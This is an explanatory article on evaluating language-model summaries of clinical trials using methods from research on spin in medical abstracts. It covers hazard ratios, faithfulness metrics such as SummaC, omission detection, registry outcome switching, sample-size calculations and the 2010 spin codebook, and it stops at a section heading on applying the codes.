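# Measuring unfaithful summaries with methods from research on spin in medical abstracts

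## What spin is and what checks on model summaries measure

In research on medical publishing, spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than they are. Since 2010, researchers have searched for it systematically in published reports of clinical trials, in the abstracts of those reports, and in press releases and news stories. Language models now write many summaries of the same kinds of text. Evaluators mostly measure whether these summaries are faithful, meaning that they agree with their source, whether or not the source is right, so a faithful summary can still carry spin.

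### Reading the result of a trial

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign patients to one of two or more treatments. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so any later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance. Statistical tests help researchers judge which.

Researchers in a clinical trial measure many things about each patient. Before the trial begins, they name one of them (occasionally a few) as the primary outcome, then design the trial and choose the number of patients to test it. Everything else is a secondary outcome. Naming the primary outcome in advance guards against authors choosing which outcome to feature after seeing the data, when they could often find a significant one by chance. If a treatment does nothing, a single outcome still has a one-in-twenty chance of passing the usual test of significance. With ten independent outcomes,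 the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a breast cancer trial published in 2002 beside a version that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. The trial compared two drugs, fulvestrant and anastrozole, in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. The primary outcome was time to progression, meaning how long patients went before their cancer got worse.

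| Outcome | Fulvestrant | Anastrozole | Comparison | In the published abstract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to progression (primary), median | 5.4 months | 3.4 months | hazard ratio 0.92 (0.74 to 1.14), P = .43 | yes |
| Time to treatment failure, median | 4.6 months | 3.3 months | hazard ratio 0.96 (0.77 to 1.19), P = .69 | no |
| Patients whose tumours responded | 17.5% | 17.5% | no difference | yes |
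| Response, or stable disease for at least 24 weeks | 42.2% | 36.1% | P = .26 | yes |
| Duration of response, median among responders | 19.0 months | 10.8 months | ratio 1.35 (1.10 to 1.67) using all patients, P < .01 | yes |
| Deaths at the time of analysis | 35.4% | 33.5% | no test given | no |

A hazard ratio compares the rates at which something happens in two groups. Here 0.92 means that, at any given time, patients on fulvestrant were progressing at 92 percent of the rate of patients on anastrozole; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The numbers in brackets are a 95 percent confidence interval. Researchers compute it by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial, so it gives a rough range of the true effects that fit the data. The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the two drugs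 were really equal. For time to progression, it is 43 percent. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when P is below .05, which for a ratio corresponds to a 95 percent interval that excludes 1. The primary outcome was far from significant, which makes this a nonsignificant trial.

Two drugs can differ in effect even when a trial finds "no significant difference" between them. The interval here contains 1, but it also contains 0.74, which would be a sizeable advantage for fulvestrant, and 1.14, a modest disadvantage. Small trials have wider intervals, so with ten patients, almost any two treatments will show no significant difference. *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature* (Boutron and Ravaud, 2018) lists among the common practices of spin treating a nonsignificant result as proof of equivalence or safety when the trial lacked power, meaning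 it had too few patients to detect a real difference.

To show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, researchers have to fix a margin in advance, the largest disadvantage they would still call unimportant, and then show that the interval stays within it. With a margin of 1.25 the breast cancer trial would pass. With a margin of 1.10 it would fail. The abstract gives no margin, yet its authors described fulvestrant as "as effective as" anastrozole. (An analysis that pooled this trial with a second one did find fulvestrant no worse on time to progression. A reader of the 400-patient abstract has no way of knowing that.)

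The one clearly favourable result, duration of response, is a secondary outcome and also needs care. Only 17.5 percent of patients responded, about 70 of the 400, and the response rate was the same for both drugs. The medians of 19.0 and 10.8 months cover only those patients. Because patients become responders only after treatment starts, random assignment doesn't guarantee that the two groups of responders were alike at the start. The ratio of 1.35 avoids this problem because it includes all patients.

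### What counts as spin

Much of the later research takes its definition of spin from *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010). Boutron and colleagues define spin in nonsignificant trials as "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive" that either emphasize a benefit of the experimental treatment despite no significant difference in the primary outcome, or distract the reader from the nonsignificant results. They defined "nonsignificant" as P ≥ .05 and found spin in the conclusions of more than half of the abstracts they examined.

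The phrase about motive matters in practice because a coder, the person who reads a text and decides whether it contains spin, sees only the words. Boutron and Ravaud point out that it is almost impossible to tell whether a distortion comes from a poor grasp of statistics, from imitation of what everyone else writes, or from a wish to mislead. If the definition required intent, the coder would have to guess the writer's motive. Because it doesn't, the same test applies to a sentence from a surgeon, a press officer or a language model.

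The breast cancer abstract meets the definition of spin even though it contains no false numbers. It concludes that fulvestrant was "at least as effective" as anastrozole, with efficacy results "slightly favoring" it, and recommends it as a further treatment option. It omits the deaths and the result for time to treatment failure, which showed no significant difference. The version without spin includes both and concludes that fulvestrant was not more effective. Even that wording is slightly too strong, because an interval that extends down to 0.74 does not rule out an advantage. "The trial did not show that fulvestrant was more effective" would be safer. Coders spend their time on small differences in wording like this one.

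The 2010 definition covers only nonsignificant trials. Boutron and Ravaud use a broader one, which counts as spin any reporting that fails to reflect the nature and range of the findings and could affect the impression readers form, a way of distorting science "without actually lying". It includes causal language about studies that cannot show causes, and choices of presentation. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. "Halves the risk" and "prevents one stroke per 1,000 patients" are both true, but they leave different impressions. Coders using the broader definition must judge what readers are likely to think, whereas coders using the 2010 definition can start by looking up the P value of the primary outcome.

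### From the data to the model summary

Few people learn about a trial from its data. The researchers analyse the data and write a report, then condense the report into an abstract. A press officer may turn the abstract into a press release, and journalists may write news stories from that. At each step, the writer works mainly from the previous text and usually has less space. Boutron and Ravaud describe a study that traced spin through these stages and found that spin in press releases and news stories was associated with spin in the abstracts.

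The trade publication CancerNetwork covered a conference poster that combined the results of the breast cancer trial with those of the second trial, 851 patients in all. CancerNetwork put the longer response in its headline and wrote that fulvestrant was "at least as effective" on the other key endpoints, the same phrase as in the abstract of the smaller trial.

A language model can enter at any point on this path, but it most likely enters at the abstract, which is short and free to read, while the full report is often behind a paywall. A model that receives only the abstract of the breast cancer trial has no information about the deaths. It is also likely to reuse the abstract's wording. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, compared very short summaries by researchers with summaries of the same abstracts by five open-weight models. About 46 percent of the words in the researchers'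 summaries did not occur in the abstract, compared with 33 to 40 percent for the models. If the abstract is spun, a summary that reuses its wording may repeat the spin, and Yun and colleagues found that models' plain-language versions of spun abstracts did so.

### How people and programs check faithfulness

Every faithfulness check compares the summary with some text or data, called the reference text. This is nearly always the input the model was given. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main techniques, and most systems combine two or more of them.

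Many checks on model summaries first split the summary into sentences or single claims. "Fulvestrant and anastrozole had similar response rates and patients tolerated both well" contains at least three claims, and a program (today usually a language model) lists them separately. The checker then looks for support for each claim in the reference text and reports the share of claims that are supported.

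For the comparison itself, one option is an entailment score, a program's estimate that one text logically supports a given sentence. The program is typically a small model that has learned from many pairs of texts which ones support, contradict or have no bearing on each other. SummaC, one of the older tools, works in its simplest version like this. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the sentences of the summary and $d_1, \dots, d_m$ those of the source, and let $e(d_j, s_i)$ be the estimated probability that $d_j$ supports $s_i$. Then

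$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\, e(d_j, s_i).$$

For each summary sentence, the program finds the source sentence that supports it best, then averages these support scores over the summary. AlignScore uses longer chunks of the source instead of single sentences, and its model was trained on several related tasks. MiniCheck uses a model trained on examples of unsupported claims that GPT-4 wrote.

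The other automatic option is a language-model judge, which is a general-purpose model given the source and the summary and asked whether the source supports the summary, either claim by claim or as a whole. Tamber and colleagues improve on this method by adding to the prompt other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the errors.

Developers still test all of these checks against human ratings. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful, unfaithful or unclear, according to whether the source document supported them. The annotators of FaithBench, a collection of model summaries that Tamber and colleagues use, labelled problem passages "unwanted" if they contradicted the article or lacked support in it, "benign" if they were true but missing from the article, and "questionable" if the case was doubtful. All three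 labels apply to words in the summary, so annotators cannot use them to record omissions.

These techniques are all currently used on medical text. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) scores machine-written biomedical abstracts with SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck, and *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports entailment scores alongside human ratings of clinical trial summaries. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to judge whether a medical review's abstract supports the claims in plain-language summaries of the review, and validates this procedure against three medical annotators. GPT-5.2's own summaries scored 0.976 out of 1 on this measure when it wrote them without tailoring them to a reader. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026), from the organizers of a yearly competition in biomedical text processing, reports that a language-model judge rated clinical summaries for faithfulness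 and, separately, for completeness, meaning coverage of key clinical information.

### A fully supported summary that misleads

Here is a short summary of the breast cancer abstract, of a kind that a person or a model might easily produce:

> Researchers compared fulvestrant with anastrozole in 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer. Responses lasted significantly longer with fulvestrant. Among patients who responded, the median duration was 19.0 months with fulvestrant and 10.8 months with anastrozole. Patients tolerated both drugs well.

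Checked one sentence at a time, it does very well.

| Sentence | Support in the abstract | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two drugs, 400 postmenopausal women, advanced breast cancer | the purpose, the methods and the number of patients | supported |
| Responses lasted significantly longer with fulvestrant | ratio of average durations 1.35, P < 0.01 | supported |
| 19.0 months against 10.8 months among responders | the same two medians | supported |
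| Patients tolerated both drugs well | the last sentence of the results | supported |

Splitting the sentences into smaller claims changes nothing, because each smaller claim is also supported. A reader would still think that fulvestrant was the better drug. The summary doesn't mention whether fulvestrant delays progression, which was the trial's main question, or that the same share of patients responded to each drug. In the terms of the 2010 definition, a favourable secondary result distracts from a nonsignificant primary one.

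The SummaC formula shows why the score misses omissions. The score is an average over the sentences of the summary, and a source sentence enters only as a candidate for the maximum. A source sentence that matches nothing in the summary, like the one with P = .43, therefore has no effect. A writer can even raise the score by cutting a summary sentence that is hard to support. The other checks use different methods, but they also test whether the source supports what is in the summary.

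Checking claims one at a time also misses errors that depend on how the claims fit together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests for this with summaries of books and television episodes. The researchers split each summary into events, shuffled them, and had a language model write them up in the new order as one continuous story. Each event is still true to the source, but the implied causes have changed. For example, a violent outburst that came before a breakup can now look like a reaction to it. The researchers then measured how often a checker scores the unshuffled version higher than the shuffled one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. FActScore, which verifies single facts, did so 50.45 percent of the time. GPT-4o mini, reading each text whole, had the best result, at 64.23 percent. Newer and larger models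 may well do better at reading whole texts, but a better model is little help to the fact-by-fact method, because each fact it checks is true.

### Looking for what is missing

The obvious fix is to run the check in the opposite direction and test whether the summary contains what it should. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, show that this is hard because an omission leaves no words to inspect. They prepared 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed only in that one summary in each pair lacked a chosen fact, such as the reason for a decision or a qualification. An entailment model that tested the summaries for the chosen fact ranked an incomplete summary as more suspicious than a complete one only 64 percent of the time.

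Their own method instead replaces the chosen fact in the source ("nearly three quarters" becomes "nearly two thirds"), keeps the summary fixed, and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model drops. The drop should be noticeable if the summary contains the fact and small if it doesn't. This method raised the figure to between 76 and 83 percent, depending on the model. However, adjusting for how much rewording alone changes the probabilities lowered the figure for the single-replacement version to around 60 percent, so a good part of the signal comes from the wording of the source.

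The more interesting limitation for anyone who summarizes trials is that someone has to choose the fact first, as Karkehabadi and colleagues acknowledge. People can disagree about which fact to choose from a meeting transcript or a news story, but trial researchers name their primary outcome before they have any data. Spin research is based on that outcome, and this is perhaps the most useful thing an evaluator of summaries can borrow from it.

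A general completeness score is a weaker substitute, because it rewards a summary for covering more, and the amount covered is a poor guide to whether the selection misleads. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which studies what happens to facts when several language models discuss a text, compares the two directly. A judge model received all the facts from a text and the subset that survived the discussion, and decided whether the subset would give a reader a significantly wrong understanding through omission, framing or emphasis. Subsets that kept more facts were somewhat less likely to mislead, but the correlation was only −0.31 for news and −0.26 for a set of ethics texts. Even on the news texts, the share of facts kept accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. Leaving out one caveat can mislead a reader more than leaving out several details. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a collection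 of news previews that mislead by omission, applies a similar lesson in its choice of material. It excludes plain announcements of dates and places and keeps stories that a reader can only understand by knowing why something happened or what may follow.

### Faithful to what

A check for completeness would at least catch the summary about longer responses, since the abstract contains the primary result. It would not catch this one-sentence summary: "Fulvestrant was at least as effective as anastrozole in postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer that had progressed on earlier hormone treatment." This is the abstract's conclusion, almost word for word. An entailment model would score it near the maximum, a judge looking for the key message would find it, and a careful human annotator who followed the instructions would label it faithful. All three judgments would be correct, because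 the sentence agrees with its source.

A faithful summary of a spun abstract repeats the spin, and comparing the summary with the abstract cannot detect it. People who code spin instead compare conclusions with results. For example, they ask whether a hazard ratio of 0.92 with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14 justifies the phrase "at least as effective". They can ask this whether the phrase appears in a journal, a news story or a model's output.

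The two comparisons can also give opposite results. Suppose a model with access to the full report added to its summary that 35.4 percent of the patients on fulvestrant had died, against 33.5 percent on anastrozole. Readers would learn something the abstract omits, but a check against the abstract would count the sentence as unsupported and lower the summary's faithfulness score.

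## Choosing the documents and the text to check summaries against

An evaluator first has to decide which documents to summarize and which reference text to compare the summaries with. Both decisions affect the result, sometimes more than the choice of model does. Spin researchers have faced the same decisions, and their counts show what effects to expect.

### Sampling where authors are tempted

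In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues screened 616 trial reports published in December 2006. Of these, 205 were eligible two-arm trials. The researchers coded only the 72 eligible trials that had a nonsignificant primary outcome.

One reason to choose trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes is that their investigators may be tempted to spin the results. They have often spent years on a treatment without showing that it works, and something in their table of secondary outcomes probably looks good. The other reason is that spin is easier to code in these trials. The conclusion "the drug delayed progression" has no support if the primary outcome was nonsignificant. If the outcome was significant, that conclusion is usually fair, and the coder can only judge whether it is worded too strongly.

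Trials with disappointing results are also useful for testing language models, because only they can show whether a model writes favourable summaries of everything. When a trial succeeded, a summary that calls the treatment effective is probably right, even if the model would say the same about any treatment.

Restricting the sample to trials with a clear primary outcome may exclude the trials that are easiest to spin. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) describes 43 reports of wound care trials that named no clear primary outcome. Of these, 32 gave at least one nonsignificant result in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract.

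### How much more spin nonsignificant trials contain

Chiu and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of spin, 31 of which measured how common it was. The table gives the rates for abstracts. A composite outcome counts any of several events, such as death or stroke. A nonrandomized trial assigns treatments on some basis other than chance.

| Type of study | Median share of abstracts with spin | Range | Number of measures |
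|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome | 60.5% | 40.0–68.1% | 5 |
| Superiority trials in general | 16.3% | 9.6–22.9% | 2 |
| Randomized trials with a composite outcome | 55.0% | 50.0–82.5% | 3 |
| Nonrandomized trials | 64.8% | 46.1–83.6% | 2 |
| Observational studies | 30.7% | 23.9–38.6% | 3 |

The first two rows are weak evidence that spin is almost four times as common when the primary outcome is nonsignificant, because the second row's median is the midpoint of only two measures. The lower measure comes from 114 lung cancer trials, where the coders looked for abstracts whose conclusions disagreed with the article, so an abstract that faithfully repeated a spun article would not have been counted. For main texts, Chiu and colleagues had seven measures of superiority trials in general, which are trials designed to show that a treatment is better than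 its comparator. The gap there is smaller, with a median of 34.5 percent, against 60.3 percent for trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome.

The 35 studies also defined spin differently. Twenty used some version of "reporting that misleads readers in a favourable direction", and nine looked for conclusions more favourable than the results. Three counted causal language about studies that cannot show causes, and three counted overinterpretation or extrapolation. A median across such different definitions gives only a rough idea of how common spin is. Su, van der Linden and colleagues (2021) wrote in their plan for a later review, *Published patterns of spin in biomedical literature*, that they would pool rates only if the classifications were similar enough, and would otherwise describe them in words.

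A better comparison applies one codebook to both kinds of trial. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) did this for 71 trials in myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It found spin in 14 of 22 nonsignificant trials (64 percent) and 9 of 46 significant ones (20 percent). The other three trials had stopped too early to assess, and two contained spin. After adjustment for funding, trial phase, journal impact factor and whether the report explained its sample size, trials that met their primary outcome still had lower odds of spin (odds ratio 0.15, interval 0.03 to 0.70).

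Some of this gap arises because the codebook's categories include excuses for null results and optimistic language that conflicts with the primary result, and researchers reporting a successful trial have little reason to use either. Still, the finding fits the older studies. Chiu and colleagues looked at many possible predictors of spin, and a nonsignificant primary outcome was the only one that several studies had linked to it.

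### Why recent rates run from 8 to 100 percent

Two newer studies of nonsignificant trials found rates of spin that differ by about a factor of two. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found spin in 35 of 66 allergy and immunology trials, or 53 percent. Muller, Ferreira and Bejarano (2025) studied 119 nonsignificant trials from leading medical journals and found spin in 26 percent of abstracts, 26 percent of full texts and 33 percent of the accompanying infographics. The journals' prestige alone doesn't explain the lower figures, since Hamdan and colleagues also searched the most cited journals in their field.

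*Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (2025) covers trials regardless of their results. A language model flagged possible or probable spin in 43.5 percent of trial abstracts (230 of 529), compared with 35 percent of all the myeloma trials.

Rates of spin vary even more among systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and often pool their results. Most researchers who measure spin in these reviews use a list of 21 kinds that can occur in the abstract, nine of which experts ranked as most severe. Pires, Galdino‐Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses*, applied the full list to 13 reviews of root canal treatment and found spin in 12 abstracts. The most common problem, found in nine abstracts, was not stating how many studies or patients contributed to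 the main results. Only three abstracts had a severe kind of spin, so the rate is 92 percent if all 21 kinds count and 23 percent if only the severe ones do.

The other studies follow this pattern, though not perfectly:

- Khan, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy*, counted only the nine severe kinds and found them in 7.9 percent of 114 abstracts.
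- Balogun, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews*, found some spin in 51.9 percent of 54 abstracts on arm and hand surgery, and severe spin in 38.9 percent.
- Galdino-Santos, Elagami and colleagues (2026), in *Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies*, used all 21 items and found spin in 92.3 percent of 26 abstracts on dental restorations. One of the two most common items was failure to declare conflicts of interest.
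- *Spin and reporting bias in the use of platelet-rich plasma* (2025) reports at least one kind of spin in all 79 reviews of a treatment for arthritic knees. Here 85 percent had a severe kind, a beneficial claim based on studies at high risk of bias, so a long list is only part of the explanation.

Looking for spin on only one topic can also lower the rate found. Scimex's *How to find and fix 'spin' in research summarising the science* describes a study of 100 reviews that looked only at spin about harms. The study found such spin in 28 of the 58 reviews that had assessed harms and in 6 of the 42 that had not.

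The measured rate of spin in trials also depends on the coding rules. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026) reports spin in 88.4 percent of 147 small preliminary trials in hip and knee replacement. Such trials are meant to test whether a larger trial is feasible, so the coders counted any emphasis on the treatment's benefits over feasibility as spin, and found it in 81.6 percent. The more familiar kind of spin, presenting nonsignificant or unfeasible results as effective or feasible, occurred in 27.2 percent.

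*Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026) counts an abstract as spun if it doesn't mention adverse events, and 90 percent of the 160 abstracts didn't. Without that item, at least 80 percent would still have counted as spun, because only 25 abstracts had just one item of spin.

The long lists of what counts as spin work poorly for testing summaries, because a three-sentence summary will rarely mention conflicts of interest, the number of contributing studies and adverse events. If each omission counts as spin, nearly every summary fails and the test cannot separate a good summarizer from a bad one. Published rates are also poor benchmarks for a model. If an evaluator's coders find spin in 40 percent of its summaries, comparing that figure with published rates of 26 percent from one study or 53 percent from another shows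 little about the model. The figure needs to be compared with the rate in human-written abstracts of the same trials, coded by the same people under the same rules.

### Funding is a poor way to find spin

Industry funding appears to be a weak guide to which trials contain spin. Chiu and colleagues pooled seven studies, covering 1,110 papers, that had compared industry funding with other funding. Industry-funded papers contained spin 1.08 times as often as the others, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.34. The upper end would mean a third more spin in industry-funded papers, which is still small beside the threefold difference between nonsignificant and significant myeloma trials.

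A raw comparison of the myeloma trials could mislead. Spin occurred in 8 of 12 trials with nonprofit funding and 14 of 54 with industry or mixed funding, but the nonprofit trials had also met their primary outcome less often (5 of 12, compared with 30 of 37 for trials with purely pharmaceutical funding). After Singstock and colleagues adjusted for this and the other characteristics, funding no longer predicted spin significantly. Neither did the lack of a sample-size calculation, although spin had occurred in 14 of 20 reports without one and 11 of the other 51. Hamdan and colleagues, who looked only at nonsignificant trials, found spin in 13 of 27 with industry funding, close to the rate for their whole sample.

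Industry funding does predict favourable conclusions. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites a review of 75 studies in which industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research (interval 1.19 to 1.51). This doesn't contradict the finding on spin, because a favourable conclusion is spin only if the results don't justify it. Industry-funded trials may have more favourable results, either because companies pick promising drugs or because they design trials that are more likely to favour their drugs.

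An evaluator who divides a test set into strata (groups sampled and reported separately) should therefore start with whether the primary outcome was statistically significant. The funder is worth recording but doesn't need its own stratum. Nonsignificant trials are also useful because about a quarter to two thirds of their abstracts contain spin, so a sample of them includes both spun and clean abstracts. An evaluator needs both to find out whether a model copies distortions or adds them.

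Trials with significant results still belong in the set, partly because a summarizer could play down a real benefit. If people will use the summarizer on observational studies, those need a stratum too, because the usual problem there is causal language that the design can't support. Chiu and colleagues describe a sample of 128 abstracts about nonrandomized studies of treatments, 53 percent of which used such language.

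A test set with extra nonsignificant trials overstates how often summaries would be misleading in ordinary use, unless the evaluator reweights the results. Suppose a model writes misleading summaries for 60 percent of nonsignificant trials and 10 percent of significant ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 35 percent of summaries are misleading. With the mix of the 2010 sample, where about 35 percent of trials were nonsignificant, the figure is 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 10, or 27.5 percent. Reporting the rates for significant and nonsignificant trials separately lets readers weight them to fit their own use.

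### Abstract, full report or registry record

The reference text limits what any coder or program can detect. One of the three main candidates for a trial is its registry record, an entry in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers use the record to describe the trial and name its primary outcome, ideally before the first patient joins.

| Reference text | Distortions a coder can detect with it | Distortions that stay hidden |
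|---|---|---|
| Abstract | claims without support in the abstract; conclusions that go beyond the results given there | results and cautions that the abstract omits; a changed primary outcome |
| Full report | the above, plus omitted outcomes, harms and cautions | a changed primary outcome, unless the authors disclose it; planned outcomes that the authors never published |
| Registry record | a changed primary outcome; planned outcomes missing from the publication | exaggerated wording, unless the record also includes results |

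Chiu and colleagues give an example of what the full paper adds. In a paper on a laboratory test for histoplasmosis, a fungal infection of the lungs, the authors concluded in the main text that the test "appears to be a useful method" but needed further study. In the abstract they called it "an objective test" and didn't mention the need for further study. A summary with the stronger wording would agree with the abstract, and only a coder with the full paper could see that the authors had been more careful in the main text.

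The conclusions of the full report, however, contain spin about as often as those of the abstract. Chiu and colleagues report medians of 60.3 and 60.5 percent for nonsignificant trials, and Muller and colleagues found 26 percent in both. A program that searches the full text for a supporting sentence may well find one in a discussion section that contains spin. It is safer to take the primary outcome from the methods section and the numbers from the results, and to treat the authors' interpretation as one more text to check.

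Even the methods section can be wrong about which outcome came first. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) compares 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals with their registry records. In 76 of them (26.7 percent) the primary outcome differed in some major way:

| Difference between registry and publication | Trials |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome measured at a different time | 32 |
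| Registered primary outcome missing | 21 |
| Secondary outcome promoted to primary | 13 |
| Primary outcome demoted to secondary | 6 |
| New primary outcome introduced | 4 |

Excluding changes in timing, 44 of the 285 trials (15 percent) had replaced, dropped or demoted a registered primary outcome or added a new one. Rates in other fields look similar. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) cites a review of 27 studies with a median discrepancy rate of 31 percent and a study of cancer trials with a rate of 18 percent. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) reports differences in the primary outcome for 8 of 45 trials and in secondary outcomes for 30.

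Switched outcomes affect the strata as well as the coding. If researchers promoted a significant secondary outcome and dropped the original primary one, a nonsignificant trial appears in the journal as a success. An evaluator who relies on the report will put the trial in the wrong stratum and then accept a summary that says the treatment worked. To guard against this, Hamdan and colleagues checked all 66 of their trials against the registries.

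Researchers can edit registry records while a trial is running, so the version to use is the one from before the trial began. The transfusion study used the final update, so it missed any earlier changes. Some records are also too vague to check. The gastroenterology study had to set aside 27 of 312 registered trials because their primary outcomes were imprecise.

A summary needs two separate scores. The first measures faithfulness by comparing the summary with the text the model received. The second compares the summary with the results in the full report and the primary outcome in the registry, to test whether a reader would get a fair account of the trial. If the model received only the breast cancer abstract, a summary that omits the deaths should lose points on the second score but not on the first.

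The second comparison takes longer because someone has to obtain the full reports and look up each registry entry. An evaluator with little time could do it for the nonsignificant stratum and a random sample of the rest, where it would mainly catch switched outcomes.

### How many trials to code

Suppose an evaluator codes $n$ randomly chosen trials and finds distortion in a share $p$ of their summaries. The 95 percent margin of error is approximately

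$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The margin is largest when $p$ is one half, which is close to the rate of spin in several samples of nonsignificant trials. In the 2010 sample, 72 of 205 eligible two-arm trials (about 35 percent) were nonsignificant, so 200 random trials of this kind would include about 70 nonsignificant ones. With $n = 70$ and $p = 0.5$, the margin is 0.117, so a measured rate of 50 percent could reflect a true rate from 38 to 62 percent.

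To find the number of trials for a chosen margin, solve the formula for $n$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

For a margin of 5 points, this gives 384.2, which rounds up to 385 trials. The table uses the proportions of the 2010 sample to show how this number affects the search.

| Nonsignificant trials coded | Margin at a rate of 50% | Eligible two-arm trials needed | Trial reports to screen |
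|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12 points | 200 | 600 |
| 100 | 10 points | 285 | 860 |
| 200 | 7 points | 570 | 1,700 |
| 385 | 5 points | 1,100 | 3,300 |

Stricter entry rules raise the last column. Hamdan and colleagues, who required registration and excluded early-phase trials, screened 1,248 articles to get their 66.

Few evaluators will code 385 trials by hand, and many don't need to, because small samples are enough to detect large differences. In the myeloma study, the rates for nonsignificant and significant trials differed by 44 points. Even with only 22 and 46 trials, the margin of error on that difference is about 23 points, so it is clearly more than chance. A difference of 10 points between two summarizers is harder to establish. If each summarizes its own random set of 70 nonsignificant trials, and the rates are 50 and 40 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 16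 points, which is larger than the difference itself.

Giving both models the same 70 trials reduces the margin of error on the difference between their rates, because the trials that are hard for both cancel out. For example, both models might distort the results of 25 trials, with only the first distorting another 10 and only the second another 3. The rates are still 50 and 40 percent, but the margin of error on the difference falls to about 10 percentage points.

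When five models summarize the same 70 trials, the 350 summaries are not independent. All five models may repeat the spin in a badly spun abstract, so one unlucky choice of document can produce five distorted summaries. The number of trials, not the number of summaries, limits how far the result applies to trials outside the test set.

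## Coding conclusions against results

Once an evaluator has the trials and their primary results, coders decide whether those results support each conclusion. They use a codebook, a set of written rules for recognizing each kind of distortion, because careful readers easily disagree about a phrase like "at least as effective". The most reused codebook comes from *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, a 2010 study by Boutron and colleagues. Of the 34 studies of spin in published articles that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, nine used or adapted it. Another 23 used their own instruments, only 11 of which had been piloted or tested for reliability.

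### The 2010 codebook

Boutron and colleagues built their categories from what authors actually wrote about disappointing results. They developed a standard form in a pilot test, and two readers then used it to appraise each of the 72 reports of nonsignificant trials. The readers looked for three strategies:

- **Focusing on other results that are significant.** These can come from secondary outcomes, from subgroups, from an analysis that leaves out some patients, or from comparing one group with its own starting point. The last is especially weak evidence, since many patients improve over time whatever treatment they receive.
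- **Reading nonsignificance as equivalence.** The authors found no significant difference and conclude that the treatments work equally well.
- **Claiming a benefit anyway.** The authors describe the treatment as effective despite the primary result.

The readers coded each section of a report separately, which allowed them to count how many sections contained spin.

| Section | Reports with spin (of 72) | Share | 95% interval |
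|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 13 | 18.0% | 10.0–28.9% |
| Abstract, results | 27 | 37.5% | 26.4–49.7% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 | 58.3% | 46.1–69.8% |
| Main text, results | 21 | 29.2% | 19.0–41.1% |
| Main text, discussion | 31 | 43.1% | 31.4–55.3% |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 | 50.0% | 38.0–62.0% |

At least 15 abstracts (42 minus 27) had spin in the conclusion but not in the results section. In those abstracts, the evidence against the conclusion is a line or two above it, so a coder can detect the spin from the abstract alone, and a good summarizer could too.

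More than 40 percent of the reports had spin in at least two of the three main-text sections. Counting the sections that contain spin is a reasonable way to measure its extent in a long report, but a summary of three or four sentences has no sections to count. An evaluator could instead record whether the spin is in the headline or first sentence, since some readers will stop there.

Boutron and colleagues also graded the conclusions by how strongly they were spun:

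| Level | Rule for a conclusion that contains spin |
|---|---|
| High | no uncertainty in the wording, no call for further trials and no acknowledgement that the primary result was nonsignificant; or a recommendation to use the treatment in practice |
| Moderate | some uncertainty or a call for further trials, but no acknowledgement of the primary result |
| Low | both uncertainty and a call for further trials, or an acknowledgement of the primary result |

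They rated 24 of the 72 abstract conclusions (33.3 percent) as having high spin. Across the eight studies that used these levels, Chiu and colleagues report high spin in 141 of 474 abstract conclusions (30 percent) and 75 of 346 main-text conclusions (22 percent).

Boutron and colleagues warned that they had not validated the levels and that the levels are not a score. Chiu and colleagues later called the instrument "valid and reliable", a stronger claim than its developers had made for the levels. Validating the levels would mean showing that readers of "high" conclusions misjudge the treatment more than readers of "moderate" ones. Until someone does that, an evaluator can report how many summaries fall into each level but shouldn't code the levels as 1, 2 and 3 and compare averages. Averaging would treat two moderate summaries as exactly as bad as one high and one low, without evidence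 that they are.

### The codes applied to the breast cancer trial

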